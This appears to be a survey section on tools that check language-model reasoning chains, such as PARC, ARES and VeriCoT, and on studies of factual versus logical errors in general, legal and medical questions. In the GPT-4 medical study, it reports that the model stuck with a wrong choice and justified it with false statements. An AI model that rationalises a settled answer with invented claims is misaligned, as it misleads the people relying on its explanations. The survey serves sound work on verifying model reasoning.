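A chain checker tests the steps of a finished chain, usually without first training on thousands of labelled steps. It may use an ordinary language model, a logic solver or both. Most checkers test for entailment, which means whether one text follows from another, so they need some claims to start from. Of three checkers from 2025, Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains has no test for those starting claims, ARES has a setting for doubt about them, and VeriCoT writes out the unstated ones so that another model can assess them.

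### Linking each step to the steps it needs

Mukherjee and colleagues designed Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC) for mathematics. Language models that read a whole chain tend to pass wrong steps, partly because irrelevant text distracts them. PARC cuts down what the checking model reads:

1. A language model reads the question and the chain so far, and lists the earlier steps that the current step depends on.
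2. A language model looks for mathematical errors in the step on its own, then checks whether the step is consistent with the listed steps.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but depends on a wrong step, the program marks it as a propagated error.

The test chains came from Llama 3.1 8B, which answered problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o then inserted mistakes into some of the correct chains. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and the researchers disagreed with its error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked. Mukherjee and colleagues report that PARC raised the accuracy of error detection by 6 to 16 percentage points. Small models benefited less, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on competition problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

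The table gives the accuracy of two larger models on grade-school problems where the chain had reached a wrong answer:

| Model and what it read | Correct steps | Original errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, listed steps only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole chain | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, listed steps only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

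PARC's largest gain is on propagated errors, and much of it probably comes from the third stage, where the program works out which later steps inherit a mistake. The model only has to find the original mistake, whereas a model that reads the whole chain has to recognise propagated errors itself.

The models also fault more correct steps than before, perhaps partly because a good step looks unsupported when a link is missing. The larger models found roughly 90% or more of the right links. People leave out links too. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, used a logic solver to test 386 human-written derivations in which every step cites its support. They found 230 steps that did not follow from the claims cited, but 191 of these followed from the full set of premises supplied with the problem. A checker given only the cited claims would have faulted all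 191.

PARC does little about a false starting claim because it takes premises only from earlier steps. In the museum chain, "The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992" comes first, so it has no earlier steps to conflict with, and it contains no calculation to check. The checking model might remember the right date, but neither check requires it to. PARC becomes useful once something else has marked the date as wrong, because its links then show which later steps depend on it. As with PRMs, this limitation matters little in mathematics.

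### Scoring steps by the claims already accepted

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability, You et al.) gives each step a probability instead of a verdict. It divides a chain into base claims, which come with the task, and derived claims, which the model adds. It scores each derived claim by how strongly the claims accepted so far support it. A claim with a 30% chance of being acceptable counts as support for later claims 30% of the time.

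The score of derived claim cₖ is

τₖ = Σ Pr[S] × E(S, cₖ)

The sum runs over every subset S of the claims before cₖ. Pr[S] is the probability that S is exactly the set of accepted claims, and E(S, cₖ) is the probability that S entails cₖ. A language model supplies E, for instance by choosing from a seven-point scale on which "very likely" counts as 1 and "likely" as 0.8.

With 20 earlier claims there are about a million possible sets, so ARES samples them:

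1. Include each base claim with a fixed probability, called its prior.
2. Ask the language model how likely the first derived claim is, given the included claims, and record the answer.
3. Include that derived claim with the recorded probability, then do the same for the next one, to the end of the chain.
4. Repeat the whole run N times and average the recorded probabilities for each claim.

To estimate all m scores to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

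N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten derived claims and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 265 runs. The "guarantee" in the paper's title covers only sampling error. If the language model misjudges whether one claim follows from others, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

#### Results

You and colleagues compared ARES with a language model that judges the whole chain at once, and with a simpler entailment check that treats all earlier claims as accepted. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for good and bad steps. F1 here combines precision (how many of the flagged steps are really bad) with recall (how many of the bad steps get flagged). These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the language model:

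| Test set | ARES | Judge of whole chain | All earlier claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (altered mathematics solutions) | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 |
| DeltaBench (long model-written chains) | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipe steps) | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 |

ARES outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on ClaimTrees, a dataset You and colleagues built to contain many propagated errors. Its chains apply rules such as "if I have H3, I can derive AZ". In one chain, the model derives SG using a rule that does not exist, then correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. The judge scores the second step 1, but ARES scores it 0 because SG never entered the accepted set. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

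On the two datasets closest to ordinary use, ARES scored about the same as the better of the two alternatives. You et al. explain that natural chains contain fewer propagated errors and that annotators do not always mark them. With a smaller language model, Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 0.636 on PRMBench and the judge scored 0.675.

#### A false base claim

You et al. assume that "external mechanisms" have validated the base claims. To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose the base claims are "The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992" and "The gallery opened 15 years after that", and the derived claim is "The gallery opened in 2007". The second base claim has a prior of 1. The language model assigns the entailment a probability of 1 given both base claims, and 0.1 without the launch date.

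If the launch date also has a prior of 1, the score is 1 × 1 = 1, the highest possible, for a conclusion that is two years out. If the prior is 0.6, the score is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

The doubt about the date has carried over to the conclusion. It also carries over to the next claim, "By 2025 it had been open for 18 years". Suppose this has an entailment of 1 when the accepted claims include 2007, and of 0.1 when they include neither 2007 nor the launch date. Its score is

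0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.676

The later claim scores slightly higher because "2007" sometimes gets into the accepted set without the launch date, and then supports it fully.

ARES can handle a doubtful premise, but someone has to give that premise a low prior. In their main experiments, You and colleagues gave every base claim a prior of 0.95, as a buffer against overloading the language model with information, not as an estimate of truth. With that prior on the false launch date, 1992, the false conclusion that the gallery opened in 2007 scores 0.955. A chain that starts from the true date, 1990, and concludes 2005 gets the same score. If a fact-checker had set the prior of the 1992 claim to 0.05, the false conclusion would have scored 0.145.

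Their experiments do not test this use, because in ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes they created errors by removing a base claim, such as a rule or an ingredient, and never by making one false.

Recalled premises fit awkwardly into the scheme. If a model recalls a launch date halfway through a chain, the date is by definition a derived claim, because it did not come with the task. ARES then checks whether the earlier claims entail the date, and they do not, even if it is correct. You and colleagues recognise that a claim can fail to follow without being false. For example, nothing about Sarah's running shoes entails that she lives in Philadelphia, but she may well live there. A user can list the date among the base claims, where ARES assumes it is true, or leave it among the derived claims, where ARES will tend to reject it even if it is true. Only the language model's own memory could give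 ARES a basis for treating 1990 and 1992 differently as launch dates.

### Translating the chain into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, go further and try to find every premise that a chain needs, including the unstated ones. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every child who lives with a parent qualifies". Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then checks whether each conclusion follows from the premises. It adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises, and if the resulting set cannot all be true, the conclusion follows.

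A step passes if it follows from the claims VeriCoT has already accepted. If it contradicts them, VeriCoT records a contradiction. If it does neither, a language model proposes premises that might support it, drawing on the question, an attached document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these premises, discards any that conflict with the accepted claims, and runs the solver again. If the step still does not follow, VeriCoT labels it "ungrounded". Some steps fail earlier because the model cannot translate them.

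#### Charlie's benefits

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. An attached document gives the rule. The chain has four steps:

| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | Question |
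| Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023. | Someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
| Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. | None | |

In logic, the common-sense premise in the second row is

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

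With 2005 and 2023, this gives an age of at most 18, as the step claims. The rule in the third step follows from the document's broader rule because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The last step needs no new information. Without such a rule in the document, the third step would have been ungrounded.

Feng and colleagues get one detail of their explanation wrong. They write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the chain had included "Charlie is at most 15". But the premise is only that he is no older than 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both statements, so the claim would be unsupported rather than contradicted. To find a contradiction, VeriCoT would need another premise that sets a minimum age above 15.

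If the question has Charlie's birth year wrong and he was really born in 2000, he is too old for the benefit under this rule. All four steps still pass, because VeriCoT copies the birth year from the question and treats it as a premise.

#### How well a pass predicts a right answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for ProofWriter's small logic puzzles, BioASQ's biomedical questions with research abstracts attached, and SARA's questions about tax law.

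| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Chains that passed were right more often than chains in general on all three datasets, and Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is fair for ProofWriter, where the puzzle states all the facts and rules, but the evidence from the other two datasets is weak. About 86 of the 340 BioASQ chains passed, so their 2.9-point advantage in accuracy amounts to two or three more correct answers. In SARA, about 56 of 367 chains passed, and their advantage amounts to about four more correct answers.

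A failed check is even weaker evidence about the answer than a passed one. By the same figures, about 80% of the BioASQ chains that failed had the right answer, as did 79% in SARA and 61% in ProofWriter. VeriCoT may still have been right to fail them, since a chain can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. But a user who discarded every failed chain would lose most of the right answers in biomedicine and law.

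The most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often make assumptions that sound plausible but lack support. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the chain uses the fact that a mouse eats a tiger and adds that no other animal eats anything, which is not in the puzzle. The conclusion did not depend on the extra claim, and the chain passed after the model rewrote it.

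Sound chains also omit many premises. When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation in VeriCoT, the pass rates fell to 3.3% for ProofWriter, 2.9% for BioASQ and 0.6% for SARA. The solver alone rejects nearly every chain, so VeriCoT's usefulness depends on the premises that the language model adds.

#### Who checks the added premises

A language model can add a bad premise. Feng and colleagues give the example of "the sky is purple", which VeriCoT might list as a premise the chain depends on. They therefore add an optional judge, another language model. If a premise supposedly comes from a document, the judge checks whether the document supports it. If the premise is common sense, the judge decides only whether it is acceptable in context.

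The judge approved 87% to 96% of the premises from documents and questions, depending on the test set. It approved 93.0% of common-sense premises in BioASQ, 90.5% in ProofWriter and 83.9% in SARA. Because these percentages are the judge's own verdicts, they show that two uses of a language model mostly agree, not that the premises are true.

Feng and colleagues also gave the results of failed checks back to the model and had it rewrite its chain, which raised the pass rate by an average of 12.3 points. Adding the judge's comments to the solver's made little difference. The pass rate after rewriting was 60.6% with the judge and 60.1% without it for ProofWriter, 36.9% and 33.4% for BioASQ, and 23.0% and 25.2% for SARA. The final answers were slightly less accurate with the judge on all three sets, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Feng and colleagues think the solver's feedback was more informative. The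 experiment measured whether the judge's comments help a model rewrite a chain, not whether the judge catches false premises.

The false launch date shows why that second question matters. Suppose a chain includes the claim that the Hubble telescope went into space in 1992. The question being answered does not give the date, so VeriCoT prompts a language model for a supporting premise. If that model learned the same wrong date, it may well supply "The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992". Z3 confirms that the sentence follows from itself, and only the judge can still reject it. Like a PRM, the judge can check the date only against what it learned in training.

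Bad inferences can get through in a similar way, because generating premises can turn an inference error, which a solver is good at finding, into a premise error it cannot detect. For the chain about the black widow and the peaches, the language model could add the false "if-then" premise that makes the argument valid. The solver would then pass the inference, and the judge would have to reject the premise.

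### What a solver settles

Z3 can often show conclusively whether a set of formulas is consistent and whether another formula follows from it. This is an advantage over a language model's opinion, and anyone can repeat the check. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the formal version of a chain follows from the inferred premises, but cannot guarantee that the premises or the original chain are correct.

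When premises conflict, the solver can show that they cannot all be true, but not which is false. One BioASQ chain concludes that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, let large therapeutic molecules through. VeriCoT took from the source text the premise that the pores pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and added as common sense that large polymer drugs weigh more than that. These premises contradict the conclusion, so the chain failed. Yet the source text also describes the delivery of large polymer drugs by this route as possible. Deciding whether the error lies in the conclusion, in the added premise, or in reading "up to 1,000" as a strict limit takes some knowledge of biology.

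Conflicting premises also cause a technical problem because, in classical logic, they entail every statement. If a checker accepted both 1990 and 1992 as the telescope's only launch year, it could "prove" that the gallery opened in 1850. Ansari and Liza therefore test the premises for consistency separately, and do not count a step as supported if its premises conflict. VeriCoT guards against this by discarding generated premises that conflict with what it has already accepted.

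The solver also depends on the translation, because it cannot check the translation against the meaning of the original sentence. Of the 39 steps in Ansari and Liza's study that did not follow even from the full premises, people had reasoned badly in 21, the translation into logic was wrong in 11, and the dataset contained an annotation mistake in 7. Ansari and Liza also inspected 50 steps that had passed and found faithful translations in 46. Ordinary prose is harder to translate than these short logic-puzzle steps, which came with a formal vocabulary. For example, VeriCoT could not translate a step in a tax-law chain that said there "might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic could not express possibility.

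Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish translation errors from reasoning errors in *SymDiag* by translating each chain twice. One translation stays close to the text, while the other first restates each step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. If the two versions differ widely, or if an apparent error disappears after a minor rewording that fits the text, SymDiag attributes the problem to the translation. Otherwise it attributes the problem to the reasoning and gives evidence, such as a missing premise or a counterexample in which the earlier claims hold but the step is false. Such a counterexample shows that the step does not follow from the earlier claims, but not whether those claims are true.

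### Fixing the premises before reading the chain

If a language model lists a problem's premises after reading the chain, it may invent whatever premises the chain needs. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model list the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone. In a later call, the model reads the chain and translates it into a structured form. A program checks the calculations, and a language model audits the steps that a program cannot check.

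When Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking wrote the chains, up to five rounds of checking and repair raised accuracy from 83.3% to 90.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 60.3% to 89.3% on planning a robot's route. Listing the premises in a separate first stage accounts for only part of this gain. When Zhong and colleagues merged that stage with the next, accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. It fell from 94.7% to 88.4% on a set of easier planning tasks and rose slightly, from 69.3% to 70.7%, on questions about family relationships.

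VeryTrace treats facts from the question as "indisputable", so a false premise in the question still passes. It handles recalled premises less predictably. Its audit checks whether each assumption in the chain is consistent with a list of assumptions, which can include background knowledge. If the model listed 1990 as the year of Hubble's launch, a chain that used 1992 would fail. If it listed no date, 1992 would not conflict with the list. VeryTrace has an advantage over VeriCoT because the model recalls the facts without first seeing the chain's mistake, though it may still make the same mistake independently.

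Several systems from 2026 check steps while the model is still writing the chain. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) adds a formal check after each step, and *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) builds both retrieval and a solver into the process, in deliberate contrast to VeriCoT. In *SAFE* (2026), a verifier compares each proposed step with a set of supplied passages and sends it back for revision if it finds an error. If an early check covers premises, it can catch a false one before later steps build on it. *SAFE* does this for claims that the passages address, but a purely formal check needs another source for its premises.

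### Adding a search for facts

Chen and colleagues combine several of these methods in ReasonDiag, a tool that helps people inspect long chains. It links steps with PARC's method and tests inferences with Z3. It also sends checkable steps to a fact-checking program, which breaks them into smaller claims and searches the web for evidence.

In one of their case studies, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about how many at-bats a certain baseball player had in 1977. It first gives the statistics with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeat the statistics as established facts, although the model has found no new evidence. An entailment check could miss this change and pass the later steps, because an earlier step contains the same figures.

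Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 chains containing 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80.1% of the errors, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5 using a simple prompt. But only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, and its F1 was lower, at 0.386 against 0.470. The false alarms are partly deliberate, because ReasonDiag flags a factual claim when the sources it finds conflict or when it finds none. It also flags an inference for even a small unstated assumption, and leaves a person to sort the results. The published figures combine factual and logical errors, so readers can't tell from them how many false premises the web search caught.

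## How often errors start in premises: factual, legal and medical questions

A few studies label factual and logical mistakes separately. On general-knowledge questions, a recalled fact was about twice as likely to be false as an inference was to be invalid. The comparison is less clear in law and medicine, because the studies' categories mix the two kinds of error or because one chain often contains both. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of how chains go wrong than of how often today's best models fail.

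### General-knowledge questions

The clearest comparison comes from REVEAL, the collection of chains that Jacovi and colleagues had people label step by step. Three models from 2022 and 2023 wrote its 1,002 chains in answer to 704 questions. Some questions require combining two facts from Wikipedia, some are about sport, and some ask for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The models had no documents to consult, so nearly all the facts in the chains are recalled premises.

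In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacked full support from the evidence, while only 18.5% contained a logically wrong step. This gap probably overstates how much more often errors start in premises, because annotators had at most three Wikipedia paragraphs to check against and had to mark many true statements as unsupported. Ungrounded steps were also the most common reason for failure in VeriCoT, and that result needs the same caution.

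A better estimate starts from the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues checked by hand, of which 19 were false. For 13 of the 21 true steps, the search had found relevant paragraphs, but confirming the step took further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the paragraphs were irrelevant. Unsupported steps made up 38.6% of all factual steps, so if the sample is typical, the share of factual steps that were both unsupported and false is

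0.386 × 19/40 ≈ 0.18

In addition, Wikipedia contradicted about 11% of the 1,979 factual steps. Contradictions made up 6% of the 3,502 step-paragraph pairs, and each involved a different step because annotators stopped checking a step at its first contradiction.

| What the evidence showed | Share of factual steps | Estimated false steps, as a share of all factual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 43.8% | Close to none |
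| No support | 38.6% | 18% |
| Contradiction | About 11% | 11% |
| Partial support | About 7% | Unknown |

About 29% of the factual steps were therefore false, compared with 12.5% of the inferences. The chains also contained more factual steps than inferences (1,979 against 1,250), so false factual steps outnumbered bad inferences by nearly four to one. If every factual step without full support had counted as false, the ratio would have been about seven to one.

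These estimates are rough. With only 40 hand-checked steps, the 18% could easily be anything from 12% to 24%. Jacovi and colleagues also took ten steps from each of the four sets of questions, although unsupported steps were probably more common in some sets than in others. For instance, the estimation problems were designed to be hard to answer from Wikipedia. The labelling rules also make inferences look slightly better, because annotators judged every factual step but didn't judge the inferences that came after a bad one in the same chain.

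Jacovi and colleagues also tested how well language models could do the annotators' job, and the models scored higher on checking facts than on judging inferences. To test fact-checking, they gave each model a step and a Wikipedia paragraph and asked whether the paragraph supported the step. PaLM 2, the best of the prompted models, had a macro-F1 score of 85.9 on this task and 77.6 on judging inferences. GPT-3 scored 81.4 and 59.4. All the prompted models called inferences correct too often.

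The models that wrote the chains therefore made more mistakes about facts than about logic, and the reverse was true of the models that checked them. But the checkers were given a paragraph to check against, so they didn't have to search for the facts themselves. They also did worse when they had to distinguish contradicted steps from unconfirmed ones. PaLM 2's score on facts then fell to 70.7, though three-way choices are generally harder.

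Asking about facts and logic separately helped too. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it judged a whole chain at once, and 76.4 when it judged the facts and the inferences step by step and a program combined the verdicts. GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9.

### Legal questions

Mishra and colleagues tested language models on civil procedure, the rules that govern how lawsuits proceed. They took 175 multiple-choice questions from a study guide for American law students. Each question came with an explanation of the relevant rules and exceptions, so the models did not have to recall the law. Five models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions, and GPT-4o then looked for errors in all 875 chains of reasoning.

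| Model | Right answers | Right answers with error-free chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.7% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 13.1% |

On these figures, two in five of GPT-4o's right answers came with a flawed chain. That is probably an overestimate, because the judge, also GPT-4o, raised many false alarms. Mishra and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 120 chains from the other four models, and it found fault with 44 of the 405 steps (11%) that people had labelled error-free. GPT-4o's own chains average 5.6 steps before the final answer. If each error-free step had an independent 11% chance of being flagged, nearly half of all flawless chains of that length would contain at least one false alarm. On the 30 questions where people labelled the chains, GPT-4 Turbo answered 60%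 correctly and 50% both correctly and with an error-free chain, a much smaller gap than in the table.

One published example shows a false alarm. A model wrote that the intent of Marla, the woman whose legal home depends on her plans, was "somewhat ambiguous". GPT-4o marked this as an error because her plans were open-ended. But Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous when they explain the case, and the model's chain of reasoning reached the right answer.

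The study is also easy to misread on the question of where errors start. Mishra and colleagues report that "premise-level" errors are widespread, but they call every step before the final answer a premise. The human annotators gave 131 error labels to the 537 steps they read:

| "Premise-level" error | Labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 115 | Misunderstanding a rule or the situation, leaving out part of the context, applying a rule wrongly or incompletely |
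| Factual hallucination | 8 | Contradicting the facts of the case or inventing new ones |
| Irrelevant premise | 8 | A step that does not help to answer the question |

A factual hallucination is usually a premise error, but an irrelevant step may be true. The 115 misinterpretations in the first row are a mixture, because a model that misstates a rule has a false premise, while one that misapplies a correctly stated rule has made a bad inference. Depending on how they divide, premise errors make up between 6% and 94% of the labels.

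Mishra and colleagues' own descriptions point towards the lower end of the range. In an appendix, they explain misinterpretation as drawing wrong inferences from the information in the chain. They also observe that much of a typical chain repeats the supplied context, and that most errors occur in the smaller part where the model decides something new. So most of the "premise-level" errors in this study may well have been inference errors.

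That result should not carry over to legal questions in general, because Mishra and colleagues gave the model the relevant rules. This removed most opportunities for it to recall a false premise, such as a nonexistent precedent. A lawyer who asks a model a legal question does not usually attach a summary of all the relevant rules, so the model has to recall them.

### Medical questions

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A medical expert on the team read 50 of its chains of reasoning and recorded whether each contained any of three kinds of error.

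| Error in the chain | Right answers (16 chains) | Wrong answers (34 chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Misreading of the question or context | 1 | 17 |

Reasoning errors appear in 29 of the 34 chains with wrong answers (which the paper gives as 86%) and knowledge errors in 25 (74%). The counts add up to 54, so at least 20 of the chains contained both. The labels do not show which error caused the wrong answer in those chains, or whether it took both, so the counts do not establish that reasoning was the main cause.

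The knowledge category covers missing knowledge as well as false premises. A model that lacks a fact may write nothing false about it and still fail to reach a conclusion. Of the chains with wrong answers, 47% never narrowed the options down to one.

A model can get the same question wrong through a false premise or a faulty inference. One question describes a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia and asks which factor most strongly indicates a poor outlook. The correct choice is his chromosome abnormality, but InstructGPT chose his age in two of the chains that Liévin and colleagues print. In one, it wrote that children under ten are much more likely to relapse. The conclusion follows from this premise, but the premise is false, because being under ten is, if anything, a good sign. In the other, it listed the boy's age, chromosomes and first symptoms as risk factors for infection, then concluded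 that age was the strongest sign of a poor outlook. Even if all three were risk factors, the chain gives no reason to single out age. Scoring only the answers would not distinguish these two errors.

#### GPT-4's wrong answers

A larger study used the same examination and a better model. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-4's answers to 5,072 questions in August 2023, of which 919 were wrong. They recruited 44 people with medical or biomedical degrees to annotate 300 of the wrong answers, and three people annotated each one. They kept only the labels that at least two of the three had chosen, which left 191 answers.

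The most common errors were "sticking with the wrong diagnosis" (26.9%) and "incorrect or vague conclusion" (22.2%), both of which Roy and colleagues class as failures of reasoning. Unsupported medical claims came next. For 28.8% of the answers, the annotators found GPT-4's explanation reasonable even though they knew its choice was wrong.

On these counts, premises were a smaller problem than reasoning. But the categories are hard to apply, as the paper's own example of "sticking with the wrong diagnosis" shows. Explanations in this category are, by definition, factually sound. In the example, a boy has signs of diabetes, and the correct option is that his body contains less potassium than normal. GPT-4 rejected this option on the grounds that total body potassium is usually high in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In fact, patients with the condition are typically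 short of potassium even when the level in their blood looks normal or high. The annotators labeled the error a failure of reasoning, but the explanation also contains a false recalled premise that bears directly on the answer.

GPT-4 named another option as correct before it wrote the sentence about potassium. That order was typical. When "sticking with the wrong diagnosis" appeared with other errors, it came first in 60% of cases and last in 26%. When the other error was invented information about the patient, the wrong diagnosis came first in 77% of cases. Roy and colleagues concluded that once GPT-4 had made a choice, it treated it as true and justified it by any means, including false statements.

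If they are right, some false premises resulted from a wrong answer rather than causing it. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked GPT-4 to explain its answer and say why the other options were wrong, and GPT-4 often gave the answer first. Current reasoning models write a long chain before they answer, so premises have more chance to affect the result, but a model can still settle on an answer early in the chain and spend the rest defending it.

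### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) replaces error labels with two scores for each chain. GPT-4o first divides the chain into t steps. For the Knowledge Index, it picks out the medical knowledge in each step, retrieves the matching facts from medical textbooks, and decides whether the step agrees with them:

Knowledge Index = (number of steps that agree with the textbooks) / t

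The second score, Information Gain, measures how far the steps move a reader towards the right answer. The reader is another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. After each step i, a program calculates the probability Pᵢ that this model would write the right answer, given the question and the steps so far. It converts the probability to perplexity, which for an answer of N tokens (words or parts of words) is

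PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of the right answer, and higher if it is not. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

Information Gain = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ) = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

The second form follows because the intermediate terms cancel, so only the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps affect the score. If a chain lowers perplexity from 8 to 2 in three steps, it scores 2. If the model adds three harmless repetitions, the same chain scores 1. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that training on worked examples reduced Information Gain by an average of 38.9%. The paper partly attributes the fall to redundant steps, and the formula does not separate padding from poor logic.

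Information Gain does not measure validity either. When the museum question asks whether the gallery was open by the end of 2010, the false launch date of 1992 still points towards the right answer, "yes", so the step can have a positive gain, for the same reason that continuation labels can mark it as good. When the question asks how long the gallery had been open, a valid calculation from 1992 gives 18 years, which makes the right answer, 20, look less likely. A valid inference can therefore have a negative gain.

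The Knowledge Index comes closer to measuring whether the premises are true, but it also covers medical conclusions that the model derived, such as a diagnosis, so a bad inference can lower it.

Given those limits, the results suggest that knowledge matters a great deal in medicine. Across the trained models, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain on four of five medical benchmarks. When each model's scores were averaged over all five, accuracy had a correlation of 0.998 with the Knowledge Index and about 0.7 with Information Gain. The model with the highest Knowledge Index, 64.2, answered 60.0% of the questions correctly, and the model with the lowest, 54.3, answered 31.5% correctly.

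The correlation of 0.998 between accuracy and the Knowledge Index is not conclusive, because it comes from a handful of versions of two related models, each with 7 billion parameters. The versions differ in their starting model and training, either of which could affect both measures. Correct knowledge was also not always enough to get the answer right. In one of the paper's examples, every step agrees with the textbooks, but the model recommends a steroid without considering the correct choice, a drug with fewer side effects.

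### Reasoning models from 2025

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. They collected chains from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and had GPT-4o mark which types of failure each chain contained. About half of the models are reasoning models. The table shows how often these models' chains contained each type of failure on two sets of text questions. MMLU-Pro includes questions on law and health, and LogiQA2 tests logical reasoning about short passages.

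| Failure | MMLU-Pro | LogiQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | 51.1% | 39.7% |
| Misreading of the question | 41.9% | 32.8% |
| Gap in knowledge | 41.6% | 25.0% |
| Factual error | 26.1% | 7.1% |

Factual errors were much more common on the questions that require more knowledge. Invalid inferences were the most common failure on both sets, but this does not necessarily contradict REVEAL, because a misread question also gives a chain a false premise. Counting both misreadings and factual errors, between 42% and 68% of the MMLU-Pro chains had a premise error, depending on how many chains had both. The figure for invalid inferences falls within that range, so the table does not show whether premise errors or invalid inferences were more common.

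The grading method is another reason for doubt. GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it judged each chain, so it may often have marked an inference invalid because the final answer was wrong. It found an invalid inference in 51.1% of the MMLU-Pro chains, close to the 48.6% of answers that were wrong.

Across all the text questions, the models reached the right answer in 18.6% of the chains with an invalid inference, but in only 3.7% of those with a factual error. False facts may be harder to recover from, since rereading a chain can expose a bad inference but not a wrong date. GPT-4o may also have detected false facts mainly when the answer was already known to be wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues stress that their figures show associations, not causes.

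They also examined seven frontier models on 198 advanced science questions. For those models, they reported behaviours such as self-correction and planning, but did not divide the errors into factual and logical ones.

### Correcting one premise and running the chain again

Error counts show which mistakes a chain contains. Finding out which mistake produced the wrong answer takes an experiment:

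1. Take a chain with a wrong answer and find its first false premise.
2. Replace that premise with a true one, keep everything before it, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the model finish the chain many times, and count the right answers.
4. Do the same with the false premise left in place.

The effect of the premise is the difference between the two success rates:

effect = P(right answer | true premise) − P(right answer | false premise)

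Suppose a model finishes the original museum question eight times from each starting point. Starting from "The Hubble telescope went into space in 1990", it gets 20 years seven times. Starting from "1992", it gets 20 years only once, after correcting the date. The effect is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, so the false date accounts for most of the failures. The same sampling method produces continuation labels for PRMs, but here it compares two versions of one step.

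The fourth stage matters because answers can change without any correction. In January 2024, Roy and colleagues retested GPT-4 on the 919 questions it had got wrong, and it answered 214 of them correctly. OpenAI may have updated the model in the intervening five months, and some answers would probably have changed by chance. A researcher who had corrected a premise in each chain and skipped the comparison could have attributed all 214 correct answers to the corrections.

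A chain with two errors needs more than one correction. Suppose the model starts the museum chain from 1992 and also makes a slip of ten years in the final subtraction. A researcher can edit either mistake, or both, and work out the answer that results:

| Launch date in the chain | Subtraction wrong | Subtraction right |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 28 years | 18 years |
| 1990 | 30 years | 20 years |

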